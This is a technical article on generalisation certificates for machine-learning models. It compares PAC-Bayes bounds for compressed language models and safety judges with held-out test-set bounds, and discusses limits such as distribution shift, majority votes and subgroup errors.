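Tokens in a text depend on one another, so Lotfi and colleagues treat whole documents as the examples. Their bound covers the average loss per token on new documents from the same source as OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Because there are far fewer documents than tokens, the compressed model file must be short for the bound to be useful. They trained the 124-million-weight GPT-2 small from scratch, restricting its low-rank updates to a random low-dimensional subspace.

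The certified loss was 12.12 bits, while the measured loss on validation data was 10.53 and guessing gives 15.62. The model is therefore certified to do at least as well as a guess among about 4,450 tokens, out of roughly 50,000. An ordinary GPT-2 has a validation loss of 4.35 bits, equivalent to guessing among about 20 tokens, but its bound was a vacuous 70.76. The certified model often wrote ungrammatical text. Versions with up to 849 million weights also had certificates of about 12 bits.

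### Counting tokens instead of documents

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) allows much longer files by using every token as a data point. It replaces the independence assumption with a property of martingales, which are sequences whose next step has a known average given the past. The resulting guarantee is narrower. For each token in the dataset, the preceding text is kept fixed and the token is redrawn from the process that generates such text. The bound covers the average loss on these redrawn tokens, but not the loss on tokens in new contexts.

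They applied it to public versions of Meta's LLaMA models that other researchers had compressed to two, three or four bits per weight, using the Amber dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. For the 2-bit, 7-billion-weight LLaMA2 model, the certified loss was 4.28 bits, compared with 14.97 for guessing. The certified top-1 error, the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction is wrong, was 47.6%.

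By the formula, two bits for each of 7 billion weights, spread over 1.2 trillion tokens, add about 6 percentage points to the top-1 error. Estimating the training error from a sample of 10,000 tokens adds another 1.2 points, so the measured error must have been around 40%. The 70-billion-weight model predicts better but has a worse certificate, 56.2%. About 20 points of that come from the file, so its measured error was around 35%.

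### How the bounds change with scale

That comparison holds the dataset fixed while the model grows, but developers usually train larger models on more data. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) compares models whose training data grows with their size. It uses Pythia models, a public family trained on a text collection called the Pile, at the point where each had seen about 20 tokens per weight. This ratio gives roughly the best performance for a given amount of computing.

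Their bound covers the same kind of redrawn tokens, for a model that has been smoothed and rounded to b bits per weight. Write C for the file's length in nats divided by the number of tokens, which is about b ln 2/20. The certified loss exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + the loss added by rounding

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The leading term is proportional to C, whereas in the earlier token-level bound it was proportional to √C. This is a large improvement when C is small.

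For a typical case with b = 3, Finzi and colleagues put the total at about 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits. The training loss is around 2 nats, and guessing gives 11 nats. In their experiments, with b = 4, the bound improved with scale because Σ and the rounding loss both fell. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because the rounding failed. At a fixed number of bits per weight, the two largest terms in the bound, C ln V and √(2C), did not shrink.

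Shrinking them requires a file that grows more slowly than the model. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe the training data instead of the weights, using a teacher model and a student model. At each step:

1. The student generates possible training samples from its own predictions, using a random seed that anyone can reproduce.
2. The teacher, which has learned from real text, selects one of them.
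3. The file records only the number of the selected sample.
4. The student trains on that sample.

Anyone with the file can repeat the student's training without the teacher. Each training step adds about as many bits to the file as the KL divergence of the teacher's predictions from the student's, so a step on which they agree adds almost none. For compute-optimal language models, the file comes to about 1 bit per weight. In Finzi and colleagues' formula, going from four bits per weight to one lowers the sum of the two largest terms from about 2.1 nats to 0.6.

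Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds so far for models with billions of weights, which tighten with scale. Producing the real file could take far too long, so they calculate a limit on its expected length and show that the actual length would normally be close. The certificate covers the student, an approximate copy of the teacher.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its complexity term on the number of internal features a model uses instead of the number of weights. Its bounds are much looser than the others in the table. The Pythia row shows the typical case, converted to bits, and the measured LLaMA errors are the estimates above.

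| Certified model | Loss | Bound | Measured | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, trained in a subspace | bits per token | 12.12 | 10.53 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights, 2-bit | top-1 error | 47.6% | about 40% | 99.99% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights, 2-bit | top-1 error | 56.2% | about 35% | 99.99% |
| Pythia, typical case, 3-bit | bits per token | 5.5 | 2.9 | 15.6 |
| GPT-2 small, by features | bits per token | 14.84 | 7.37 | 15.62 |
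| Gemma-2B, by features | bits per token | 13.60 | 6.43 | 17.97 |

### Certificates for the exact weights in use

Most of these certificates apply to an altered copy of the model in use. In principle, a certificate for the copy can be used to bound the original's error. If a compressed classifier is certified to have an error of at most 20%, and it disagrees with the original on at most 5% of new inputs, then the original's error is at most 25%. Measuring disagreement needs no labels. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses certifiable surrogates to obtain bounds. The method needs a surrogate that is both accurate and short to describe, and this combination has been hard to achieve on ImageNet.

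The 2-bit LLaMA models are an exception, since anyone can download and run the certified files. The top-1 certificate doesn't require smoothing, so it covers those exact weights. But it concerns next-token prediction in contexts from one dataset, which is little evidence of whether an answer is correct or safe. The chat-tuned versions have slightly worse certificates, 49.1% instead of 47.6% for the smaller model. No developer seems to have published a certificate for the exact weights of a leading commercial language model.

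A more useful certificate is possible when only a small part of the model is new. If the base model had no access to the certification data, the user can treat it as given and count only the information needed to describe the change, such as a prompt. A prompt of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 541 nats to describe if all prompts are equally likely, so with 1,000 examples and no errors the certified error bound would still be 42%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses more informative priors. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives nonvacuous bounds for training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

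*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) comes closest to a safety application. The judges are language models that decide whether another model's answer is safe. Lamb and colleagues adapt existing judges by training a very small set of numbers. For Llama-Guard-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, the smallest adaptation has one number for each of 32 layers, and each number is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale. This adaptation takes 80 bits to store, compared with 576 if every layer had its own scale.

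With the overhead for a prefix-free code, 80 bits come to about 63 nats. If the judge makes errors on 10% of 10,000 labelled examples, the certificate is about 14%, and it applies to the fixed judge that a user would run. Lamb and colleagues obtained nonvacuous and often tight certificates across five judges and four benchmarks, for both the error rate and the Brier score, which also penalises misplaced confidence. Tightness depended more on the size of the adaptation than on the size of the base model.

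The loss here is an error that matters for safety, and the distribution consists of prompts paired with one model's answers. The certificate holds only while that model, its settings and the mix of prompts stay the same. Changing the system prompt means computing the certificate again.

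## Does a held-out test give a tighter certificate?

A held-out test usually gives a tighter certificate. For the MNIST network with the 20.7% Gaussian certificate, a test on 10,000 fresh images gives an upper limit of about 12.5% on the error rate. PAC-Bayes bounds have an advantage mainly when labelled examples are scarce, or when developers have already tested many versions of a model on the same examples.

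### The binomial bound

Suppose someone trains a network, fixes its weights, and then runs it on m labelled examples that played no part in training or choosing it. If the network's true risk is p, each example produces an error with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of seeing k errors or fewer is then a sum of binomial terms:

B(m, k, p) = the sum, over j from 0 to k, of (m choose j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʲ

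B(m, k, p) falls as p rises. The test-set bound is the largest p for which B(m, k, p) is at least δ. At any higher error rate, the probability of seeing k or fewer errors would be less than δ.

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the true risk p. It falls below p only if the number of errors k is so small that B(m, k, p) < δ. If k* is the largest such k, the bound fails only when there are k* errors or fewer, which has probability B(m, k*, p) < δ. Langford calls the bound "essentially, perfectly tight" because, for a classifier with a large enough true risk, it fails almost exactly a fraction δ of the time.

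With no errors, B(m, 0, p) is (1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this equal to δ gives

p = 1 − δ^(1/m) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m

If a network makes no errors on m held-out examples, the upper limit on its true error rate at 95% confidence is ln(1/δ)/m, or about 3/m, because ln(1/δ) is 2.996. One error raises the limit to about 4.7/m, and three errors raise it to about 7.8/m.

Many people instead report the measured error rate plus or minus two standard errors. Langford warns against this because the binomial distribution is not close to a Gaussian when errors are rare. If the test finds no errors, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true error rate is known to be exactly zero.

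The test-set bound needs no prior or KL divergence because the network was fixed before anyone looked at the test examples. Only ln(1/δ) remains, without the complexity term that the bound for a single compressed network needs to account for choosing the network using the data. The test-set bound holds for any number of weights and any training method, and the tester doesn't need access to the weights. It also covers an ordinary network with fixed weights, whereas a factorised Gaussian certificate covers only the randomised classifier.

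### The MNIST networks

Ujváry and colleagues report test errors of 12.0% for the Gaussian posterior and 6.9% for the sampled Gibbs posterior. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of the 12.0% figure is √(0.12 × 0.88/10,000), or 0.32 percentage points. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 12.5%, and the exact binomial calculation agrees to within 0.02 points. The same method gives an upper bound of 7.3% for the Gibbs posterior.

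These limits assume the tester draws a new network for each test image, so the errors are independent coin flips. Averaging over several networks per image gives losses between 0 and 1, and the binomial formula doesn't strictly apply to these. The Chernoff bound, kl(r‖R) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m, is still valid and only slightly looser.

| Upper limit at 95% confidence | Gaussian | Gibbs |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes, strict method | 20.7% | 17.6% (estimate) |
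| Chernoff, 10,000 test images | 12.8% | 7.5% |
| Binomial, 10,000 test images | 12.5% | 7.3% |
| Measured test error | 12.0% | 6.9% |

Moving from PAC-Bayes to a test set lowers the Gaussian's certificate by 8.2 points, while changing the posterior lowers it by 3.1. When both posteriors use the same number of weight samples, the reductions grow to 10.3 points for the test set and 5.3 for the posterior. The two reductions are about equal only in the asymptotic figures, at 7.3 points for the test set and 7.2 for the posterior.

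A held-out test can also certify the Gibbs sampler's networks, because it doesn't use their KL divergence, which is unknown. A classifier that stored all 19,800 sampled networks and picked one at random for each prediction would have a valid error limit of about 7.3%, whether or not the chains had converged.

The test set adds 10,000 labelled images that the PAC-Bayes certificate doesn't need, but a held-out test still gives a tighter certificate if its images have to come out of the original 60,000. Ujváry and colleagues also trained on 30,000 images, which gave test errors of 12.6% for the Gaussian and 9.7% for the Gibbs posterior. If the networks made errors at the same rates on the other 30,000 images, the binomial limits would be 13.0% and 10.0%. The Gaussian's PAC-Bayes certificate from all 60,000 images is 19.9%, even with the more generous allowance for sampling.

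A user who can test a network with fixed weights gains even more. García-Pérez and colleagues trained a factorised Gaussian posterior on MNIST and obtained an error certificate of 33.5%. The randomised classifier misclassified 16.3% of the test images, but a single network that used the mean of every weight misclassified only 9.6%. The test-set upper bound on that network's error is about 10%. The drop from 33.5% to about 10% therefore comes partly from a tighter bound and partly from no longer adding noise to the weights.

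### The smallest rate that each method can certify

The smallest certificate the kl bound can give is 1 − exp(−c), where c = ln(2√n/δ)/n. This requires no training errors and zero KL divergence. For n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 9.19 and the certificate is 0.00015, or about one error in 6,500. If the network makes no errors on 60,000 held-out examples, the test gives a certificate of 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

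The threefold difference comes entirely from the factor 2√n, which is needed for the bound to hold for every posterior at once. A real posterior also has a nonzero KL divergence from the prior, which loosens the certificate far more. The table gives the number of error-free examples needed to certify a given rate at 95% confidence. The last column uses the KL divergence of 1,176 nats from the worked MNIST certificate and assumes, in the bound's favour, that it wouldn't grow with more data.

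| Certified error rate | Test set | kl bound, no KL divergence | kl bound, 1,176 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 690 | 118,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 8,200 | 1.2 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 94,000 | 11.9 million |

With a KL divergence of this size, PAC-Bayes needs about 400 times as many examples as a held-out test. This is a serious disadvantage at the low failure rates that regulators may demand.

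### Thirty examples

Withholding data for testing hurts most when there is little of it, so PAC-Bayes should have its best chance of beating a held-out test on very small datasets. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, tested this with 30 and 60 examples. They optimised almost everything that affects each kind of bound to see how tight it could be in principle.

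Each task was to classify points on a line into two classes, with labels generated by thresholding a random smooth function. They trained a neural network on 80,000 such tasks to turn a small dataset into a prior and a posterior over the weights of a simple classifier, both Gaussians with correlations. The network was trained to minimise the average value of the bound, and in some versions they also learned the form of the PAC-Bayes inequality. For comparison, they trained similar networks to produce classifiers with low error on held-out points. They varied the share of examples used for the prior, or for training in the test-set method, from zero to 80%. They averaged the results over 1,024 new tasks, with δ = 0.1.

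With 40% of the data used for the prior, the best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound. But the binomial test-set bound was tighter still, and was tightest with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing.

The standard kl bound was the loosest, partly because of its logarithmic term. With 30 examples, no errors and no KL divergence, it cannot go below 14.5% at δ = 0.1. A test on 18 examples without errors gives 12.0%. One of Catoni's bounds and the learned inequality gave better PAC-Bayes results. Catoni's bound avoids the logarithmic term but has a parameter the user must fix in advance. Foong and colleagues could tune it on thousands of similar tasks, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

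They also proved that part of the disadvantage comes from the usual proof. Most PAC-Bayes bounds follow from one general theorem, in which the user chooses a convex function to compare the empirical and true risk. If the user fixes this function beforehand, the resulting bound is on average at least as high as the kl bound without its ln(2√n) term. When the posterior equals the prior, the kl bound without that term is the Chernoff test-set bound, which is looser than the binomial bound whenever there are errors. With one error in 18 examples and δ = 0.1, the Chernoff bound is 24% and the binomial bound is 20%. When they wrote, it was an open problem whether a different proof could produce a PAC-Bayes bound that reduces to the binomial one.

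However, the classifier with the tighter certificate performed worse. When trained on 40% of the data, the test-set classifier had roughly double the true risk of the PAC-Bayes classifier, which had learned from all 30 examples. Someone who needs an accurate classifier could reasonably prefer the one with the looser guarantee. Foong and colleagues caution that their one-dimensional tasks may not represent realistic datasets.

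### When withheld data is expensive

A developer who sets aside test examples has to deploy a network trained on less data. Retraining on everything after the test doesn't solve the problem, because the certificate covers only the network that took the test. Langford notes that for some learning problems the extra examples could reduce the true error from 50% to zero. PAC-Bayes with a data-free prior certifies a posterior trained on every example. (A trained prior gives up part of this advantage, and may amount to a test set in disguise.)

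Experiments on real data suggest that this advantage disappears quickly. Langford compared the two methods for support vector machines on eight datasets with 145 to 1,428 examples. The test-set bounds used 30% of the data and were clearly tighter, even when the PAC-Bayes bound used all of it. A related bound for decision trees penalises the choices the learning algorithm makes and uses all the data for training. On the smaller datasets, it was sometimes tighter than a bound from a held-out 20%.

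Lamb and colleagues examined when a held-out test gives a tighter certificate than PAC-Bayes for their compressed safety judges. They held out between 0.1% and 50% of the data and compared the resulting test limits with PAC-Bayes certificates computed on the full training set.

| Benchmark | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | Test limit tighter from about 10% held out |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | Test limit tighter from about 10% held out |
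| Aegis | 28,984 | Test limit tighter from about 1% held out |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | The two within 3 points of each other |

With very small test sets, the PAC-Bayes certificate was tighter by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. But 10% of Egida is 79 examples, so a fairly small test set was enough to give a comparable limit. The paper's test limits also come from inverting the kl divergence, and the binomial formula would have been tighter for error rates. For one small judge on Egida, the PAC-Bayes certificate was 39.4% and the test error was 20.4%. A judge with a similar error rate on 79 held-out examples (16 errors) would have a binomial limit of about 29%.

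### Testing many versions on the same examples

The test-set bound assumes that nobody used the test examples to choose the network. Developers who test one version, change something and test again break this assumption, so the final version may just happen to suit those examples.

The correction is small if all the versions exist before anyone sees a test result. With K versions, replacing δ by δ/K makes all K limits hold at once. For 1,000 versions and 10,000 test images, this raises the limit from 12.5% to only 13.3% when the measured error is 12%, and from 0.03% to 0.1% when there are no errors.

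Reusing a held-out test set makes the certificate much looser when each result influences the next version. Suppose a developer learns the exact number of errors after every test on 10,000 images. Each test has 10,001 possible results, so after 100 tests the developer could have arrived at any of 10,001¹⁰⁰ different versions. A bound that covers all of them needs an extra term of 100 ln(10,001), or 921 nats. Langford counts the same way for training algorithms, using a record of the data-dependent choices to describe the final classifier. If the next version has a measured error of 12%, the Chernoff limit is about 30%, which is worse than the PAC-Bayes certificate.

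That calculation allows for the worst possible use of the results, so actual overfitting to the test set may be much smaller. But the developer cannot claim the original 12.5% limit without an argument that the feedback did no harm.

Restricting the feedback helps a great deal. Suppose the tester announces only whether each version meets a threshold set in advance, and testing stops at the first success. The developer can then reach a 100th version only after 99 failures, so if everything else about the development process was fixed beforehand, the whole sequence of versions was too. The correction for testing 100 versions is then ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and the upper limit for a 12% error is 13.1%. Another solution is to collect new test examples for the final version.

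A PAC-Bayes bound needs no correction for the number of posteriors tried on the same data, as long as the prior stays fixed. This helps a developer who cannot get new examples and has kept no reliable record of earlier tests.

### Guiding and explaining training

A PAC-Bayes bound can also serve as a training objective, whereas training on a test-set bound would use up the test set. But Langford points out that the classifier with the smaller bound need not have the smaller true error. For example, in Lamb and colleagues' results on Egida, choosing a configuration by its PAC-Bayes certificate gave a judge with a certificate of 39.4% and a test error of 20.4%. Choosing by performance on held-out examples raised the certificate to 56.8% but lowered the test error to 16.8%. Across their four benchmarks, the average test errors were much closer, at 21.7% and 20.9% respectively.

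Another argument for PAC-Bayes is that it might explain why a network generalises. Lamb and colleagues note that two adaptations with the same held-out error get the same test limit, even if one takes a thousand bits to describe and the other a million. Their PAC-Bayes certificates would differ. However, García-Pérez and colleagues think it "very unlikely" that the framework in its current state will show why deep learning works so well, because the KL penalty grows with the number of parameters while the network's effective complexity may be much lower. An explanation of generalisation matters more to a researcher than to someone who needs an upper limit on one model's error rate.

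### Choosing a method

A single test on fresh data is the better choice when the user can set aside thousands of labelled examples, when the required error rate is very low, when the weights are secret, or when the deployed network has no random weights. With a few hundred examples or fewer, the user has to decide whether a tighter guarantee is worth a less accurate model. PAC-Bayes deserves serious consideration there, especially for a small adaptation of an existing model. It is also a reasonable fallback when developers have already used the only test set to guide many versions of the model and new labels are unavailable.

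A user can also split δ between the two bounds, compute both and report the smaller one. With δ = 0.025 for each, the test-set bound for the Gaussian MNIST network rises from 12.5% to about 12.7%.

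## What would a tight certificate still leave out?

Even if the tightness gap were zero, the certificate would bound only the average error of a randomised classifier, on independent examples from the training distribution, for the kind of mistake the loss measures. A company usually deploys one fixed network on data that change over time, and it may worry most about a particular group of users or a rare kind of failure. Some of these differences are easy to fix, but others can matter more than a gap of five points.

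### Letting the networks vote

Most products use the same weights for every prediction, but PAC-Bayes bounds apply to the average over a distribution of networks, not to any individual network, as Bernstein (2023) points out in *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons*. A certified error of 1% is compatible with a posterior in which one network in a hundred is always wrong.

One way to remove the randomness is to predict the label that gets the most votes from the posterior. If the vote is wrong on some example, at least half of the posterior's mass must lie on networks that get that example wrong. Write W for the share of the mass on such networks. The average of W over examples is the true risk R(Q), so Markov's inequality gives

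risk of the vote ≤ P(W ≥ ½) ≤ 2R(Q)

*Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) proves the factor of two with the same inequality. Applying this factor would raise the worked MNIST certificate from 19.9% to 39.8%. The worst case occurs when exactly half of the networks are wrong on some examples and none are wrong on the rest. Real majority votes are rarely like this, and *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) reports that they typically make fewer errors than the randomised classifier.

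A second-order bound uses how often two networks make the same mistake. When the majority vote is wrong, the share of networks that are wrong, W, is at least ½, so W² is at least ¼. The risk of the vote is therefore at most four times the probability that two independently drawn networks both get an example wrong. If each network had an independent 12% chance of error on every example, this bound would be 5.8%, compared with 24% from the factor of two. If all the networks made the same mistakes, it would be 48%, twice the factor-of-two bound. *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound* (2021) also notes this doubling for identical voters. Networks drawn from one narrow Gaussian probably share most of their mistakes, so the second-order bound may not help them much.

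The same paper treats the vote itself as random. It fixes a set of voters and draws their weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The kl bound then covers the average risk of such votes without a factor of two. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, certify votes whose weights they draw once and then keep. The table shows their results for votes among decision trees.

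| Method | MNIST bound | MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST bound | Fashion-MNIST test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of two | 47.2% | 22.4% | 53.2% | 25.3% |
| Second-order | 44.8% | 14.3% | 58.7% | 21.1% |
| Random votes | 15.9% | 14.9% | 22.6% | 21.4% |
| Fixed votes | 16.0% | 14.8% | 22.6% | 21.4% |

Fixing the votes barely raises the bound here, but the guarantee is slightly weaker than it looks. Bastian and colleagues trained two sets of trees, each on half of the data, and the bound covers the average risk of two votes, so either vote alone could have an error of up to 32%. On their two-class datasets, which needed only one vote, the bound rose more when data were scarce. On a dataset of 306 examples, it rose from 42.2% to 51.5%.

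### Drawing one network and keeping it

The method that Bastian and colleagues apply to votes also works for a single neural network. The user fits a posterior Q, draws one set of weights w from it, and uses that network for every prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the training set and the draw,

kl( r(w) ‖ R(w) ) ≤ [ ln( Q(w)/P(w) ) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n

A disintegrated bound replaces the KL divergence, which is the average of the log ratio over Q, with the log ratio for the chosen network.

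For a factorised Gaussian, it is easy to estimate how much the certificate could rise if it covered a single network drawn from the posterior. If no weight has a larger variance under the posterior than under the prior, the variance of the log ratio is at most twice the KL divergence. In the worked certificate, the KL divergence is 1,176 nats, so the standard deviation is at most about 48 nats. A draw with a log ratio two standard deviations above average would raise the certificate by only about 0.3 points if its training error were typical. The user also no longer needs to correct for a finite number of weight samples, because the training error of one fixed network can be measured exactly.

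The user must accept the first draw or split δ among several draws. Any search over posteriors must also end before the draw, because the disintegrated bound covers only the posterior that the chosen procedure produces.

Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, replace the log ratio with a Rényi divergence, which depends on the whole of Q and P instead of the particular draw. They found the Rényi divergence easier to minimise during training because the log ratio fluctuates from draw to draw. For Gaussians with equal variances, their version uses twice the KL divergence plus a few nats. Doubling the KL divergence would raise the worked certificate to about 23.5%, so the method suits trained priors, where the KL divergence is small.

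In one MNIST setting with a trained prior, Viallard and colleagues certified single networks at 1.3% error on average, with a test error of 0.8%. The certificate for the corresponding randomised classifier was 3.6%. Most of the difference between the two certificates comes from the correction for estimating the randomised classifier's error from only 400 networks, so it does not show that a single network is easier to certify.

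### Certifying the network at the posterior mean

Many users prefer to deploy the network at the posterior mean, which is often more accurate than a random draw. A disintegrated bound does not cover that network, because the chance of drawing exactly the mean is zero. Shrinking the noise until every draw behaves like the mean would loosen the certificate. In the worked example, halving the standard deviation of all 118,282 weights would add at least 37,000 nats to the KL divergence, which would put the error certificate above 47% even with no training errors.

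Margin-based bounds do apply to the mean network. The margin of an example is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, describe one such argument, due to Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues:

1. Choose a margin γ, and restrict the posterior to networks whose scores stay within γ/4 of the mean network's scores on every possible input. The margins then differ by less than γ/2.
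2. If the mean network makes a mistake, its margin is zero or negative, so every network in the restricted posterior has a margin below γ/2.
3. A PAC-Bayes bound limits how often margins below γ/2 occur on new data, given how often they occur on the training data.
4. Whenever a sampled network has a margin below γ/2 on a training example, the mean network has a margin below γ.

The bound on the mean network's true error therefore depends on how often its training margin falls below γ. It counts correct predictions with margins that narrow as errors. It also requires noise small enough to change the scores only slightly on every input, which makes the KL divergence large.

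Lemire Paquin and colleagues use the difference in loss between the mean network and the randomised classifier instead of margins. They can measure this difference on the training data, so they only need to bound how much it changes on new data, which they do by measuring how smoothly the network's scores vary with its weights.

Neither approach gives a useful number yet. On a network with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, the smoothness bound and a margin bound by Felix Biggs and Benjamin Guedj both equalled 1. To compare the two, Lemire Paquin and colleagues had to evaluate the formulas as if there were at least six billion examples. Both bounds rose as the hidden layer became wider, although the test error did not. Of these options, only a held-out test is practical for the mean network, and it needs no derandomisation.

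### When deployment data differ from training data

Let D be the distribution of the training data and D′ that of the deployment data. Their total variation distance, TV(D, D′), is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event. A mistake by the classifier is an event, so its risk in deployment, R′(Q), satisfies

R′(Q) ≤ R(Q) + TV(D, D′) ≤ R(Q) + √( KL(D′‖D)/2 )

The second step applies Pinsker's inequality to the KL divergence between two distributions of data, not of weights. A divergence of just 0.005 nats allows the error rate to shift by up to five percentage points, as much as the largest plausible tightness gap on the small MNIST networks.

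Suppose a digit classifier has a true error of 12%, a Gaussian certificate of 20% and a Gibbs certificate of 15%. After deployment, one image in ten comes from a new scanner, and the classifier misreads 80% of those images. Its overall error becomes 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 80%, or 18.8%, so the 15% limit no longer holds. Since the total variation distance is at most 0.1, the shift bound is 15% + 10%, or 25%. This is higher than the original Gaussian certificate of 20%, even though the tightness gap is zero.

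The bound is hard to use because nobody can reliably measure the total variation distance between two collections of images without strong assumptions. A user who knows how much more common each kind of example has become can reweight the training errors instead. If no example is more than β times as likely in deployment as in training, the user multiplies each loss by the example's likelihood ratio, divides by β to keep it between 0 and 1, applies the kl bound, and multiplies the result by β. With β = 2, the certificate in the worked example rises from 19.9% to 24.2% if the weighted training error equals the unweighted one. Reweighting fails for the new scanner because its images never appeared in training.

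Alquier considers distribution shift a practical problem on which much work remains, and points to domain adaptation as one approach. Such methods can use unlabelled deployment data. In a two-class problem, the risk of the randomised classifier equals half the rate at which two sampled networks disagree, plus the rate at which both are wrong. One can measure disagreement without labels, but the rate of shared mistakes has to be inferred from the rate in training, for example by multiplying that rate by β. If almost every network misclassifies the new scanner's images in the same way, measuring disagreement will not reveal the problem.

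Collecting new labels is more reliable. In the scanner example, a test on 1,000 labelled deployment images would give an upper limit of about 21% on the error rate. The test would have to be repeated whenever the data changed again.

### Dependent examples and feedback

Most PAC-Bayes proofs use independence in only one step, to limit how far an average of losses can stray from its expected value. Alquier explains that a similar inequality for dependent data can replace this step. If the examples are independent but come from different distributions, many bounds hold unchanged, but they apply to the average of those distributions. A certificate computed on twelve months of data would apply to the average month, which may not resemble next month.

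For time series, Alquier gives a bound on the squared error of a simple forecasting model that predicts each value from the previous one:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( ν [1 + χ²(Q‖P)] / (nδ) )

The constant ν is larger when the dependence between distant observations fades slowly. The bound also uses the chi-square divergence χ² instead of the KL divergence, which makes it much looser because 1 + χ²(Q‖P) is at least exp(KL(Q‖P)). A KL divergence of only 10 nats makes this factor at least 22,000. Other bounds for dependent data avoid the exponential penalty, but they also require an assumption about how quickly the dependence fades.

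A cruder fix is to keep only observations that are far enough apart to be nearly independent. If that means keeping one in ten, the worked example has 6,000 images left. With the same KL divergence and training error, its certificate would rise from 19.9% to about 41%. Refitting the posterior would reverse part of that increase.

Feedback is harder to handle because the model changes the data on which it will be judged. A bank's fraud filter, for instance, may lead criminals to change their methods. No bound computed before deployment covers this change without a limit on how far people will adapt. Some of the filter's mistakes also go unseen, since the bank may never learn whether a blocked payment was honest.

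The bank can correct the second by letting through a small random share of the payments that the filter would block, although this lets some fraud through. If it lets through one in a hundred, it needs about 30,000 payments that the filter would block to obtain 300 outcomes. If none of those 300 payments is honest, the bank could certify that at most 1% of blocked payments are honest.

### Errors concentrated in a subgroup

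A model with an average error of 1% can have an error of 50% in a group that makes up 2% of the examples, if it makes no mistakes on the rest (0.02 × 50% = 1%). In general, limiting the average error to R limits the error in a group with share π only to R/π.

One can do better with a separate certificate for the group. In a dataset of 60,000 examples, a 2% group has 1,200. A KL divergence of 1,176 nats is then 0.98 nats per example, and the certificate is at least 62% even with no errors. A held-out test is again much tighter. With no errors on 1,200 held-out members of the group, the limit is 0.25% at 95% confidence, or 0.5% if the limits must hold for 20 groups at once.

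One can also certify several kinds of mistake together. Suppose that each prediction has one of M outcomes, such as correct, a harmless mistake or a dangerous mistake. Let r and R now be lists of the empirical and true rates of these outcomes, and let kl(r‖R) be the sum of rⱼ ln(rⱼ/Rⱼ) over all of them. The kl bound becomes

kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(N/δ) ] / n

where N is the number of ways to divide n examples among M outcomes. The proof is the same as before, except that N replaces 2√n as the limit on the average of exp(n kl). With three outcomes and 60,000 examples, the change adds only 15 nats.

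In the worked MNIST example, if the network read a 1 as a 7 on 1% of the training images, the certificate for this mistake would be about 4.4%. The bound holds for all the outcomes at once, so the user can decide afterwards how large a loss to assign to each mistake and still get a valid limit on the total loss. But the user has to define the outcomes before seeing the data.

If nobody knows which group to examine, one can bound the tail risk instead. The conditional value at risk at level α is the average loss on the worst share α of cases. No group with a share of at least α can have a higher average loss. For a loss L between 0 and 1, it equals the minimum over t of

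t + E[ max(L − t, 0) ] / α

A kl bound on the expectation gives a PAC-Bayes bound on the tail risk. A user who tries several values of t splits δ among them. Dividing by α loosens the bound. For the worst 2% of cases, the KL divergence of the worked example alone raises the bound to about 98%, even if no training loss exceeds t. For the 0-1 loss, the tail risk is R/α, capped at 1, so it contains no more information than the average.

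An average can also hide inconsistent answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers five variants of every question and gets 97% of its answers right. If it makes at most one mistake per question, it gets one variant wrong on 15% of the questions.

A certificate for single answers would not reflect this difference. Treating each question and its variants as one example, and counting a failure if any answer is wrong, fixes this. The resulting certificate is valid, but its error bound will be higher, and n is the number of questions, not answers.

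### Failures that the loss does not score

A certificate bounds only the loss that someone chose to measure. A bound on a chatbot's rate of wrong answers does not limit how often it reveals private data or encourages a dangerous plan. The certificate also counts errors against the labels it is given, so if annotators mislabel 2% of the examples, the true error rate can be two percentage points higher than the certified one.

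When people can recognise a failure, they can add it to the loss and label examples of it, but this takes time and money, and rare failures need many examples. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a million. A random sample of 60,000 inputs has only a 6% chance of containing one of these failures. The certificate may be correct, because the average risk is tiny, but it gives little protection if an attacker finds such an input and uses it repeatedly. Failures that nobody has thought of are not in the loss, so the certificate does not bound their risk.

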